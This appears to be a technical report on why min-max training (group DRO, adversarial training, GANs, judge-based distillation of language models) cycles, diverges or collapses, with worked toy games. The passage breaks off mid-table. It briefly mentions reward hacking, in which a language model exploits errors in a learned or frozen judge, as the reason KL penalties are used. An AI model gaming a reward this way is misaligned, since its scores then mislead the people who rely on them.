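# Training instability of min-max objectives at large language model scale

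## What is a min-max objective, and how is one trained?

A min-max objective is a training objective in which a model adjusts its parameters to make a loss small while an adversary adjusts some other part of the problem to make the same loss large. The mathematics comes from game theory and dates to John von Neumann's work of 1928. Machine learning researchers have used min-max objectives to generate images, to harden classifiers against tampered inputs and to keep models accurate on rare kinds of data, and they now apply them to language models as well. Min-max training has a reputation for being unstable, but "unstable" can mean several different faults, which need to be defined separately.

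### From average risk to the worst case

Ordinary training minimizes the average risk, the mean loss over the training data:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, each pair (x, y) is a training example with its correct answer, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that actually comes next. Textbooks also call this procedure empirical risk minimization. Every example counts equally, so a type of example making up one percent of the data gets one percent of the weight, however badly the model handles it.

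A min-max objective puts a maximum inside the minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{a \in A} \; L(\theta, a)$$

The adversary's setting is a, and A is the set of settings it can choose from. The inner maximization searches for the worst a for a given model. If A contains only one setting, there is nothing to maximize and the objective is an ordinary minimization. As A grows, the model has to do well in more situations, some of which may never occur. When the adversary chooses among data distributions, the method is called distributionally robust optimization (DRO). In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn that too broad a set of distributions can produce overly pessimistic models.

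### What the adversary controls

The mildest adversary chooses only how much weight each predefined group of data receives. This is group DRO:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where L_g is the average loss on group g and the weights q are non-negative and sum to one. One of the test cases of Sagawa and colleagues is MultiNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" and "nobody" turn up disproportionately in the contradictions, so a model can score well by treating negation as a sign of contradiction. The pairs that break this shortcut, where a sentence with a negation does follow, number 1,521 out of 206,175 training examples. A model could get all of them wrong and lose less than one point of average accuracy. Under group DRO it could not, because the sum above is linear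 in q and the worst choice of q puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

Raw losses are a poor basis for comparing groups of text because some text is harder to predict. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *DoReMi*, where they used group DRO to decide how much web text, Wikipedia, code and so on to include in a language model's training data. Xie explains in a blog post, also titled *DoReMi*, that minimizing the worst raw loss would just upweight the noisiest data. The method therefore uses the excess loss, which is the model's loss on a domain minus that of a reference model. The researchers trained the reference model beforehand in the ordinary way and then kept it fixed, so its loss shows how much of the text is learnable.

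A second sort of adversary perturbs something the model computes with. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training for image classifiers as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

where δ is a change to the picture and S holds the changes small enough to be acceptable, for instance a slight shift in each pixel's brightness. The maximum now sits inside the average, so each picture gets its own worst change. Words have no brightness to shift, so work on language models often perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that stand for pieces of text inside the model. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) combines such perturbations with a worst-case reweighting of the examples, so one method can contain two adversaries.

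The perturbation can also be applied to the model's own weights, as in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) proposed SAM as a way to find solutions that perform well on new data. If two settings of the weights both have a loss of 0.1, average risk rates them equally, even if the worst small nudge raises the loss to 2.0 at the first and only 0.2 at the second. SAM scores each setting by its loss after that nudge, so it favors the second, flatter one.

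The adversary may also be a neural network in its own right. In the generative adversarial network (GAN) of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a generator produces samples and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real data. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, carried the idea over to text. They trained a smaller "student" model to imitate GPT-5-Chat, from which they had only written answers. A judge, trained alongside the student, gives each answer a score D, and the two play over

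$$-\log \sigma\big(D(\text{teacher's answer}) - D(\text{student's answer})\big)$$

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The judge lowers this quantity by scoring the teacher above the student, and the student raises it by writing answers that score higher. With scores of 2 and 0 it comes to about 0.13. When the judge cannot tell the two apart and the scores are equal, it is 0.69. (The judge is the minimizing side in this notation, which changes nothing of substance.) Other methods replace the judge with an opponent, such as a second language model that writes prompts to trip up the first.

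### The alternating loop

Taken literally, the min-max formula would require a complete solution of the inner maximization for every candidate model. Nobody does this with large networks. Goodfellow and colleagues call it computationally prohibitive for their discriminator, and add that on a finite dataset it would overfit. The standard substitute is gradient descent ascent. With the model fixed for a moment, the adversary takes one or a few steps in the direction that raises the loss. With the adversary fixed, the model takes a step in the direction that lowers it:

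$$a \leftarrow a + \eta_a \nabla_a L(\theta, a), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta L(\theta, a)$$

The two step sizes η need not be equal, and some versions compute both steps from the same starting point. Either way, each side's step is computed against the other side's current parameters, which are about to change. A survey of optimization models, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), accordingly describes the procedures used for GANs as practical methods, "not exact saddle solvers".

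The upward step depends on the adversary. In group DRO it is usually an exponentiated-gradient update, which multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of the step size times the group's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Xie and colleagues use a step size of 1, so if one domain's excess loss is 0.5 higher than another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of about 1.65 in one step. They then mix in 0.1% uniform weighting, which keeps every domain's weight above zero. For perturbed inputs, the version that needs the least compute takes one step along the sign of the gradient. Stronger versions take several steps and project the result back into the permitted set after each one. SAM computes the gradient, moves the weights a fixed distance ρ along it, computes a second gradient there, and applies that second gradient to the original weights. For GANs,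 Goodfellow and colleagues allow k discriminator steps per generator step and used k = 1 in their experiments.

These loops differ in whether the adversary keeps state between steps. Group weights and a trained judge carry over from step to step, so they can lag behind the model or overshoot. SAM computes a new perturbation for each batch and then discards it, as adversarial training usually does, though the perturbation may still only roughly approximate the worst case.

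### Language models as players, and the KL penalty

When the adversary scores whole answers, the student's step uses reinforcement learning, because a language model samples text one token at a time and gradients can't pass through the sampling. In this kind of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, and a reward function (a judge, a model of human preferences or an automatic check of correctness) scores each one. The update then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

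Most such training adds a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With π for the model in training and π_ref for a fixed reference model, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[ r(x,y) \big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where x is a prompt, y the model's response, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. "Reference model" has a second meaning here. In *DoReMi* it supplies a baseline loss, while in reinforcement learning it is an anchor, most often the instruction-tuned model from which the run started, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty: a model that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's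 errors. That is reward hacking, and it happens with a frozen judge as well. A KL penalty in a min-max run is therefore no sign, by itself, that the min-max structure needed propping up. Chi and colleagues set β to 0.001.

### Where the loop is supposed to end

The classical target is a saddle point, a pair (θ\*, a\*) from which neither side gains by changing alone:

$$L(\theta^*, a) \;\le\; L(\theta^*, a^*) \;\le\; L(\theta, a^*) \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and } a$$

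Game theorists call a saddle point a Nash equilibrium. If the loss is convex in θ (bowl-shaped) and concave in a (dome-shaped), well-understood methods find such a point. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, so a saddle point may not exist. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y), where x minimizes and y maximizes. Because y can raise any value below 1 and x can lower any value above −1, no pair (x, y) is a saddle point. A training loop can therefore work correctly on this function and never settle.

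A weaker target is often enough. Jin and colleagues point out that in adversarial training the model moves first and the adversary responds. The sensible goal is then a θ that minimizes the worst-case loss, and such a θ exists for any continuous loss on a closed and bounded set. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, add that practitioners generally want the robust classifier and don't need the adversarial noise. In *DoReMi*, unusually, the researchers keep the adversary's weights, averaged over the training run, and discard the model trained against them.

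### Four faults that go by the name of instability

In cycling, the model and adversary repeat patterns without settling, and the loss rises and falls within bounds. In divergence, the parameters or the loss move ever further from a solution. Lin and colleagues list both as known outcomes of gradient descent ascent with equal step sizes. The two call for different responses. In convex-concave problems, the average over many steps approaches a solution even if the individual steps keep circling it, but averaging does not fix divergence.

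In a third fault, the loop stays stable but the model stops improving because its training signal vanishes or turns to noise. The signal can vanish in the original GAN if the generator minimizes log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a generated sample is real. The gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw score (the number it converts into D) then has size D, so when the discriminator is 99.9 percent sure that a sample is fake, the gradient is only 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximize log D instead, which gives a gradient of size 1 − D, or 0.999 in this example.

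The three language model studies below that use reinforcement learning all rely on GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from that prompt. If they differ only by the judge's random error, the division amplifies that error to the size of a real signal. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with judges that learn only from the student's latest answers. The student changes after every update, so the judge's target keeps moving, and the judge's accuracy sometimes falls below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

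The last fault is noise in the adversary's information. Group DRO needs each group's loss, but a batch gives only an estimate. In MultiNLI, a random batch of 32 examples contains nothing from the smallest group about 79 percent of the time. An earlier group DRO method put its weight on whichever group had the highest average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings and switched to gradual updates. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, where the groups themselves are estimates because math problems are grouped by how often the model currently solves them. It smooths each group's loss over time and moves a problem to a new group only once its success rate has crossed the boundary by a margin. Larger batches reduce this kind of noise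 but don't prevent cycling, which occurs even with exact gradients.

Two other problems are often reported alongside these four but are not forms of instability. The first is poor generalization. A min-max run can converge smoothly on the training data and still do badly on new examples from the worst group, as an early group DRO model did on MultiNLI, with 99.0 percent accuracy on that group in training and 66.4 percent in testing. The second is extra compute, which a method can require even when its training is stable. Each SAM update takes two backward passes through the network instead of one, while group DRO added less than 5 percent to running time in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

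### What counts as large language model scale

In this report, "large language model scale" means a generative language model with about a billion parameters or more. The MultiNLI classifier doesn't qualify because it sorts sentence pairs into three labels rather than generating text. The threshold applies to the model inside the min-max loop, whose size can differ a lot from the one in a paper's headline.

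| Work | Adversary | Models inside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | weights on data domains | 280 million parameters for the main result |
| Panaganti and colleagues | weights on difficulty groups | 1.7, 4 and 8 billion |
| Chi and colleagues | co-trained judge | 3 to 14 billion |
| Ma and colleagues | co-trained judge | 7 and 8 billion |

In *DoReMi*, an 8-billion-parameter model reached its baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. For this result, the researchers ran the min-max loop on a 280-million-parameter proxy, then trained the large model in the ordinary way, without an adversary, on data mixed according to the resulting weights. The result is good evidence that the weights transfer to a bigger model, but it doesn't show whether the loop is stable at 8 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues also tried proxies of up to a billion parameters, and they suspect that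 the group DRO optimizer works less well at the larger proxy sizes. The other three studies ran the loop on billion-parameter models, but all three started from pretrained models.

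## Why can training on a min-max objective circle or diverge?

Cycling and divergence, two of the four faults above, both happen because each player's best direction depends on the other player's current position. Both can happen even in a game where each player controls a single number, with exact gradients and no neural network.

### The product game

In the product game, one player chooses x to make xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The only saddle point is x = y = 0. The gradient with respect to x is y, and the gradient with respect to y is x, so simultaneous steps of size h give

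$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h\,x_t$$

The move (−hy, hx) is at right angles to the line from the origin to (x, y). By Pythagoras' theorem, each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the solution at the origin by 1 + h². *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves this result. With h = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5 percent per step, but after 1,000 steps the pair has circled the origin about 16 times and is about 145 times as far away as when it started.

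Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain this geometrically in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. Players taking infinitely small steps would circle the solution forever. A step of finite size follows the tangent, so it ends slightly outside the circle. Smaller steps reduce this outward drift but don't eliminate it. With a step size of h = 0.01, the same 16 turns take 10,000 steps, and the distance from the solution grows 1.65-fold.

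If the players take turns, with x moving first and y responding to the new x, the run cycles instead of diverging. The updates conserve an energy-like quantity, which for this game is x² + y² − hxy. A run with h = 0.1 that starts at (1, 0) stays between 0.976 and 1.026 from the origin, however long it lasts.

No schedule of ordinary step sizes does better. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) points out that a step with sizes α for x and β for y multiplies areas in the plane by 1 + αβ. If both sizes are zero or positive, a patch of starting points never shrinks, so the whole patch can't end up at the origin. The paper gets around this by making some steps negative. First x takes a normal step of size h while y takes a backward step of the same size, and then they swap roles. The first-order movements cancel, and each pair of steps multiplies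 both coordinates by 1 − h².

### Curvature and penalties as damping

The product game is an extreme case because neither player has any reason of its own to stay near zero. Adding a penalty of strength m on each side supplies one:

$$f(x,y) = xy + \tfrac{m}{2}x^2 - \tfrac{m}{2}y^2$$

The loss is now bowl-shaped in x and dome-shaped in y. A simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − hm)² + h². With m = 0.1 and h = 0.1, this factor is 0.9901, and after 1,000 steps the distance has shrunk to about 0.7 percent of its starting value. The players still circle, but they spiral inward.

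The distance shrinks only if the damping outweighs the outward drift, which for m = 0.1 requires h below about 0.198. Dividing the curvature m by ten divides the largest safe step size by about ten, and even with the best step size, convergence takes about a hundred times as many steps.

A KL penalty works similarly when a language model trains against a judge. The model's expected score is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its score. This is a product game with very many coordinates, and it has no curvature in the probabilities. The KL divergence from the reference model is convex in those probabilities, so the penalty adds the missing curvature. This argument does not automatically carry over to the network's weights, because the probabilities depend on them in a complicated way.

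Penalties can also move the solution. If the penalty in the toy game pulls x toward 1 instead of 0, with m still 0.1, the resting point shifts from (0, 0) to about (0.01, 0.10). How strong the penalty must be depends on the step sizes and on how strongly the players affect each other.

Training can converge even if only one player has curvature. Wang and Chizat (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games*, studied games with many variables on each side in which every x variable interacts with every y variable at random. Penalizing a single x variable typically made the whole system converge, because the rotation keeps carrying movement from the other variables into the penalized one, where it is damped. This fails, for example, if each x variable interacts only with its own partner in y, because damping one pair leaves the others circling. When interaction dominates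 and its directions are random, the speed of convergence depends on the average curvature across directions, rather than on the flattest direction as in ordinary minimization.

### A reweighting game that settles by itself

In group DRO, the model's own loss can provide the damping. Suppose a model has one parameter t, and two groups of data have losses (t − 1)² and (t + 1)². If the first group makes up 90 percent of the data, minimizing average risk gives t = 0.8, with losses of 0.04 and 3.24. Group DRO gives t = 0, where both losses are 1. With weight q on the first group and 1 − q on the second, the objective is

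$$L(t,q) = t^2 + 1 - 4t\left(q - \tfrac12\right)$$

The last term is a product game between t and q − ½. The t² term is curvature that comes from the losses without any added penalty.

In continuous time, with equal rates for both sides, gradient descent on t and the exponentiated-gradient update on q become

$$\dot t = -2t + 4\left(q-\tfrac12\right), \qquad \dot q = -4t\,q(1-q)$$

The factor −4t is the difference between the two group losses. Near the solution, q(1 − q) is about ¼, so the second equation reduces to −t. The standard test for such a system looks at its eigenvalues, which here solve λ² + 2λ + 4 = 0:

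$$\lambda = -1 \pm i\sqrt{3}$$

The real part, −1, makes deviations decay, and the imaginary part makes them rotate as they do so, which produces a damped spiral. After the first full turn, the deviation is less than 3 percent of its original size. If the group losses were t and −t instead, the objective would be (2q − 1)t, a pure product game, and the deviations would circle endlessly under the same weight rule. Curvature in the model's loss can therefore make a reweighting game converge, even though the objective is linear in the adversary's weights.

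Large discrete steps can undo this. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, give the condition for simultaneous steps of size h to converge near a solution:

$$h < \frac{2\,|\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda|}{|\lambda|^2}$$

For the two groups, the limit on h is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. At h = 0.1 each step shrinks the deviation by about 8 percent on average, while at h = 0.6 each step enlarges it by about 11 percent. Because q stays between 0 and 1, t stays within about 1.5 of zero, so the run at h = 0.6 keeps oscillating but doesn't blow up. If q were fixed at ½, gradient descent on t alone would be stable up to h = 1, so in this example the adversary halves the largest safe step. As rotation comes to dominate, the limit falls with the square of the ratio of the imaginary part to the real part.

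How well the example applies to a neural network depends on the curvature of the loss in directions that affect the group losses differently. The loss may be nearly flat in those directions, which would make the damping slow. The calculation also leaves out noise in the estimated group losses, which further disturbs training.

### Average and last iterates

An iterate is the state of the two players after a given step. Many convergence theorems concern the average of all iterates so far, not the last one. When the players alternate steps in the product game, the iterates circle forever, but their average approaches the solution at the origin, because the average of points spread around an orbit is its center. Gidel and colleagues show that the distance between the average and the solution shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. When the players step simultaneously, the average diverges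 too, because each turn is larger than the one before.

For convex-concave problems, averaging generally works if the players' settings and gradients stay bounded and the step sizes are suitable. Sagawa and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for group DRO. If the losses are convex, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√T over T steps, so halving the error bound takes four times as many steps. The proof relies on convexity, which ensures that the loss at an average of parameter settings is no higher than the average of their losses.

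Neural networks lack this property. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Swapping the two units, together with their output weights, gives different parameters but the same function. If we average the two sets of parameters, every weight becomes zero and the network outputs zero for every input. Shugart and Altschuler describe averaged iterates in GAN training as "nonsensical models". Averaging weights may still help in practice, especially if they come from nearby points in one run, but the convex theorem doesn't imply that it will. Averaging the adversary's data weights, as Xie and colleagues did in *DoReMi*, always yields a valid mixture of data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a good mixture, because the proxy model's loss isn't convex.

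Guarantees for the last iterate exist but are weaker. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Zheng, Li and So, 2026) analyzes methods that use noisy gradients on a slightly perturbed problem. After T steps, the error bound falls as T^(−1/4) if the length of the run is known in advance and as T^(−1/5) if it isn't, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps in the first case and 32 times as many in the second. These results also require a convex-concave problem. Last-iterate guarantees matter to researchers who train language models against each other, because they usually want to use the last model.

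### Extragradient, optimistic and two-time-scale steps

Write z for both players' settings together and F(z) for the pair of gradients, with the adversary's sign reversed so that subtracting F moves each player in its preferred direction. The **extragradient** method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point:

$$\tilde z_t = z_t - hF(z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - hF(\tilde z_t)$$

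Each player thus responds to the other's predicted next position. In the product game, the update for x becomes (1 − h²)x − hy, which is the damped update above with m = h. With h = 0.1, the distance again falls to 0.7 percent of its starting value in 1,000 steps. Unlike a penalty, the look-ahead does not shift the solution, but it requires two gradient computations per update.

The **optimistic** method avoids the second computation by reusing the previous gradient to estimate where the players are heading:

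$$z_{t+1} = z_t - 2hF(z_t) + hF(z_{t-1})$$

Optimistic gradient descent-ascent has to store the previous gradient. In the product game with step size h = 0.1, it reduces the distance to the equilibrium to about 0.6 percent of its starting value in 1,000 steps.

These successes depend partly on special properties of the product game. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) shows that as step sizes shrink toward zero, plain, extragradient, optimistic and alternating methods all follow the same continuous-time motion. In the product game that motion is a circle, so a tiny inward correction determines whether a method converges. Hsieh and colleagues constructed slightly different games in which the motion itself spirals onto a cycle containing no solution, and all of these methods can get trapped there. They also note that noisy gradients can stop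 extragradient and optimistic methods from converging even in bilinear games (the many-variable version of xy), unless the method reduces the noise or uses special step-size schedules.

**Two-time-scale** methods give the adversary a step size ρ times as large as the model's:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{\rho}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,a), \qquad a \leftarrow a + \eta\nabla_a L(\theta,a)$$

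If the adversary stays close to its best response, the model approximately descends the worst-case loss Φ(θ) = maxₐ L(θ, a), and the game behaves more like ordinary minimization. For example, if y in the product game is restricted to the range from −1 to 1 and responds fully at every step, then y is always the sign of x, and x moves straight toward zero until it is within one step of it. Unequal step sizes alone don't stop the unrestricted game from diverging, because areas still grow by a factor of 1 + αβ at each step.

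*Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) proves that the method finds an approximately stationary point of Φ, meaning one where the slope is close to zero, when the loss is concave in the adversary's settings, even if it isn't convex in the model's. Group DRO meets this condition because its objective is linear in q, but the theorem covers projected gradient steps, not the exponentiated-gradient update. The bounds on the number of gradient computations are loose. In the general concave case, halving the tolerated slope multiplies the bound by 64, or by 256 if the gradients are noisy.

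Choosing ρ is difficult. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, Ha (2026) studies adversaries whose gradient is large whenever they are far from their best response. Ha proves that ρ must grow in proportion to κ², where the condition number κ compares the sharpest curvature in the game with the weakest pull toward the adversary's best response. If κ is 100, ρ must be on the order of 10,000. A smaller ρ can permanently keep training away from any stationary point, and a larger one slows the model's learning. Nobody knows κ for a language model and a co-trained judge, and the assumption about the adversary's gradient may not hold for them.

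### What the theory leaves open for deep networks

The eigenvalue results describe only what happens once a run is close enough to a solution. They don't show that training gets there, and a solution may not exist. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, found GAN games with no saddle point, not even a local one, meaning a point where neither player can improve by making a small change. They propose a different target that accounts for the generator moving first and the discriminator responding.

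Finding even a stationary point can be intractable when the loss is neither convex for the model nor concave for the adversary. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that any algorithm using loss values and gradients needs, in the worst case, a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of variables or with the required precision. For ordinary nonconvex minimization, gradient descent needs only a number proportional to 1/ε² to reach precision ε. This gap applies only to the hardest functions in the class. Finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is also intractable in the worst case, yet ordinary neural network training works well. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of efficient convergence on every such problem, but it doesn't predict failure for any particular language model.

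Most of the analysis above assumes plain gradient steps, but practitioners usually train large networks with Adam or a variant of it. Adam replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones, called momentum, and divides it by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that Adam with simultaneous steps always diverges on bilinear games, whatever its settings. When there is some curvature but interaction dominates, less momentum generally allows larger stable steps, the opposite of what happens in minimization. For the damped product game with m = 0.1, their formula implies that the largest stable step is about 19 times as large without momentum as with the common setting of 0.9. Averaging old gradients makes each player respond to where its opponent used to be, while extragradient and optimistic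 steps look ahead.

The convergence proofs of Feng and colleagues assume exact gradients and a starting point near a solution, and their neural network experiments used image GANs. These results are a reason to try lower momentum when training a language model against an adversary, but they don't show how much it would help.

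## What did generative adversarial networks show about this instability?

Much of the practical evidence that min-max training is unstable comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), trained first on images and later on text. The image experiments show how training fails and which remedies help. The text experiments are closer to today's language models but used much smaller networks.

### What the game promises and how it goes wrong

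Goodfellow and colleagues worked out how a GAN would behave if both networks could represent any function. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator gives a sample x the probability

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

of being real, where p_data is the distribution of real samples and p_g is the generator's. Against this discriminator, the generator does best by reproducing the data exactly, which makes D\* equal to ½ everywhere. Training gets there if the discriminator is optimal at every step and the generator's distribution changes in small enough steps. Real training doesn't meet these conditions. The discriminator usually gets only a step or two per turn, and the generator adjusts network weights, which affect its distribution indirectly.

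Suppose half of the real images show cats and half show dogs, but the generator draws only cats. The formula gives each cat a probability of being real of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, and each dog a probability of 1. If the generator trains for a long time against this fixed discriminator, it will switch entirely to dogs. The best discriminator then gives dogs one third and cats 1, so the generator switches back to cats.

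At every point in this cycle the generator covers only half of the data, a failure called mode collapse. The discriminator's best response depends only on what the generator currently produces, so the discriminator stops penalizing images of cats once the generator stops producing them. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this collapse, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", and advised against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

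Researchers often measure mode collapse on a dataset that stacks three handwritten digits in the color channels of one image, giving 1,000 possible combinations. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) used this dataset to test a method in which the generator anticipates several of the discriminator's future updates. Anticipating more updates improved coverage, but reasonably large networks produced all 1,000 combinations even without the method, so mode collapse on this test depended partly on network size.

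A discriminator can also become so good at rejecting generated samples that the generator's gradient vanishes. The usual fix is to have the generator maximize log D, but *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the game is then no longer zero-sum and has no single loss that describes it. A GAN trained this way does not strictly have a min-max objective, although its two networks are still trained against each other.

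### The Dirac-GAN and gradient penalties

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two parameters. In their Dirac-GAN, all real data sit at the point 0, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin with slope ψ. Near the solution θ = ψ = 0, the gradients are half those of the product game. If the generator starts to one side of 0, the discriminator's slope changes to push it back. The slope keeps getting steeper until the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. At 0 the real and generated points coincide, and nothing pulls the slope back to zero.

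As in the product game, simultaneous updates diverge, alternating updates circle the solution, and giving the two players different learning rates doesn't help. The log D version of the game converges in continuous time, but extremely slowly.

Their remedy penalizes the discriminator for having a slope where the real data lie:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\lVert \nabla_x D(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

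A second version, R₂, applies the same penalty at generated samples. In the Dirac-GAN both reduce to γψ²/2, and with the standard loss the eigenvalues become

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}$$

Any positive γ makes the real parts negative, so training converges near the solution if the learning rate is small enough. At γ = 1 the rotation disappears and deviations shrink at a rate of 0.5. At γ = 10 one of the two rates falls to about 0.025, 20 times slower, because a nearly flat discriminator gives the generator little gradient. WGAN-GP, a popular earlier penalty, pulls the size of the slope toward 1 instead of 0. It does not converge in this game, because the discriminator's slope keeps moving the generator even when the generator is already correct.

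Mescheder and colleagues extended the convergence proof to general networks, but only for training that starts near a solution where the generator reproduces the data exactly. They also trained image generators on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and on celebrity faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels. These runs soon suffered mode collapse without a penalty, but the R₁ penalty kept them stable.

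### BigGAN: late collapse at larger scale

In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) scaled up an existing ImageNet generator to create BigGAN. They measured quality with the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes the generated images confidently and finds a variety of classes among them. The table shows some of their runs at 128 × 128 pixels.

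| Batch size | Parameters | Design changes | Collapse at iteration | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (earlier model) | 81.5 million | none | none by 1,000,000 | 52.5 |
| 1,024 | 81.5 million | none | none by 1,000,000 | 63.0 |
| 2,048 | 81.5 million | none | 732,000 | 76.9 |
| 2,048 | 173.5 million | none | 295,000 | 93.0 |
| 2,048 | 71.3 million | all | 371,000 | 86.9 |
| 2,048 | 158.3 million | all | 165,000 | 99.3 |

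Image quality fell from its peak to its lowest point within a few hundred iterations. Brock and colleagues therefore saved the networks regularly and reported scores from just before the collapse. The larger runs gave better images than the smaller ones even though they collapsed sooner.

Network size had a clear effect. With the same batch size and design, the wider networks collapsed in less than half as many iterations. The effect of batch size is harder to judge. By iteration 732,000, the run with batches of 2,048 had processed nearly 1.5 times as much data as the run with batches of 1,024 did in a million iterations, so the smaller-batch run might also have collapsed if it had continued.

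Penalties could prevent the collapse, but they lowered quality. An R₁ penalty of strength 10 stabilized training but reduced the Inception Score by 45 percent. At strength 1, the weakest setting that prevented sudden collapse, it reduced the score by 20 percent. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the discriminator during training, had a similar trade-off.

Brock and colleagues also restarted training from networks saved 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a collapse, making one change each time. Doubling the learning rates caused immediate collapse, although the same rates were normally stable at the start of a run. Lowering only the discriminator's learning rate also caused immediate collapse. Lowering only the generator's could delay collapse by more than 100,000 iterations, but the images stopped improving. When they froze the discriminator, the generator quickly found outputs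 that it misclassified as real, and the discriminator's loss rose above 300 from a normal range of 0 to 3. This resembles reward hacking against a frozen judge. In that experiment, continued updates to the discriminator had been preventing the generator from exploiting its errors.

The discriminators had also memorized their training data. They classified over 98 percent of the ImageNet training images correctly, but only 50 to 55 percent of held-out real images, about as well as random guessing. When the team trained on 292 million images from a collection much larger than ImageNet, runs with up to 356 million parameters stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations. So a larger network doesn't necessarily make a GAN collapse. The amount of data seems to matter too, although Brock and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of other differences between the datasets.

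### R3GAN: fewer tricks with a better loss

By the early 2020s, leading image GANs relied on many special techniques. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argued that most of them were unnecessary. Their model, R3GAN, builds on a loss that Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) proposed in *The relativistic discriminator*. With this loss, the discriminator estimates whether a real sample looks more realistic than a generated one, instead of scoring each separately. Chi and colleagues later used a loss of the same form to compare a teacher's answers with a student's.

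An ordinary discriminator may need only one boundary between real and generated images, and the generator can cross it by moving all its samples to the same place. Comparing each generated sample with a real one keeps a boundary near every real sample, which discourages the generator from ignoring parts of the data. This loss can still fail to converge, so Huang and colleagues added both R₁ and R₂. They proved convergence near a solution, then tested four combinations on the 1,000 digit combinations:

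| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | R₁ | training diverged |
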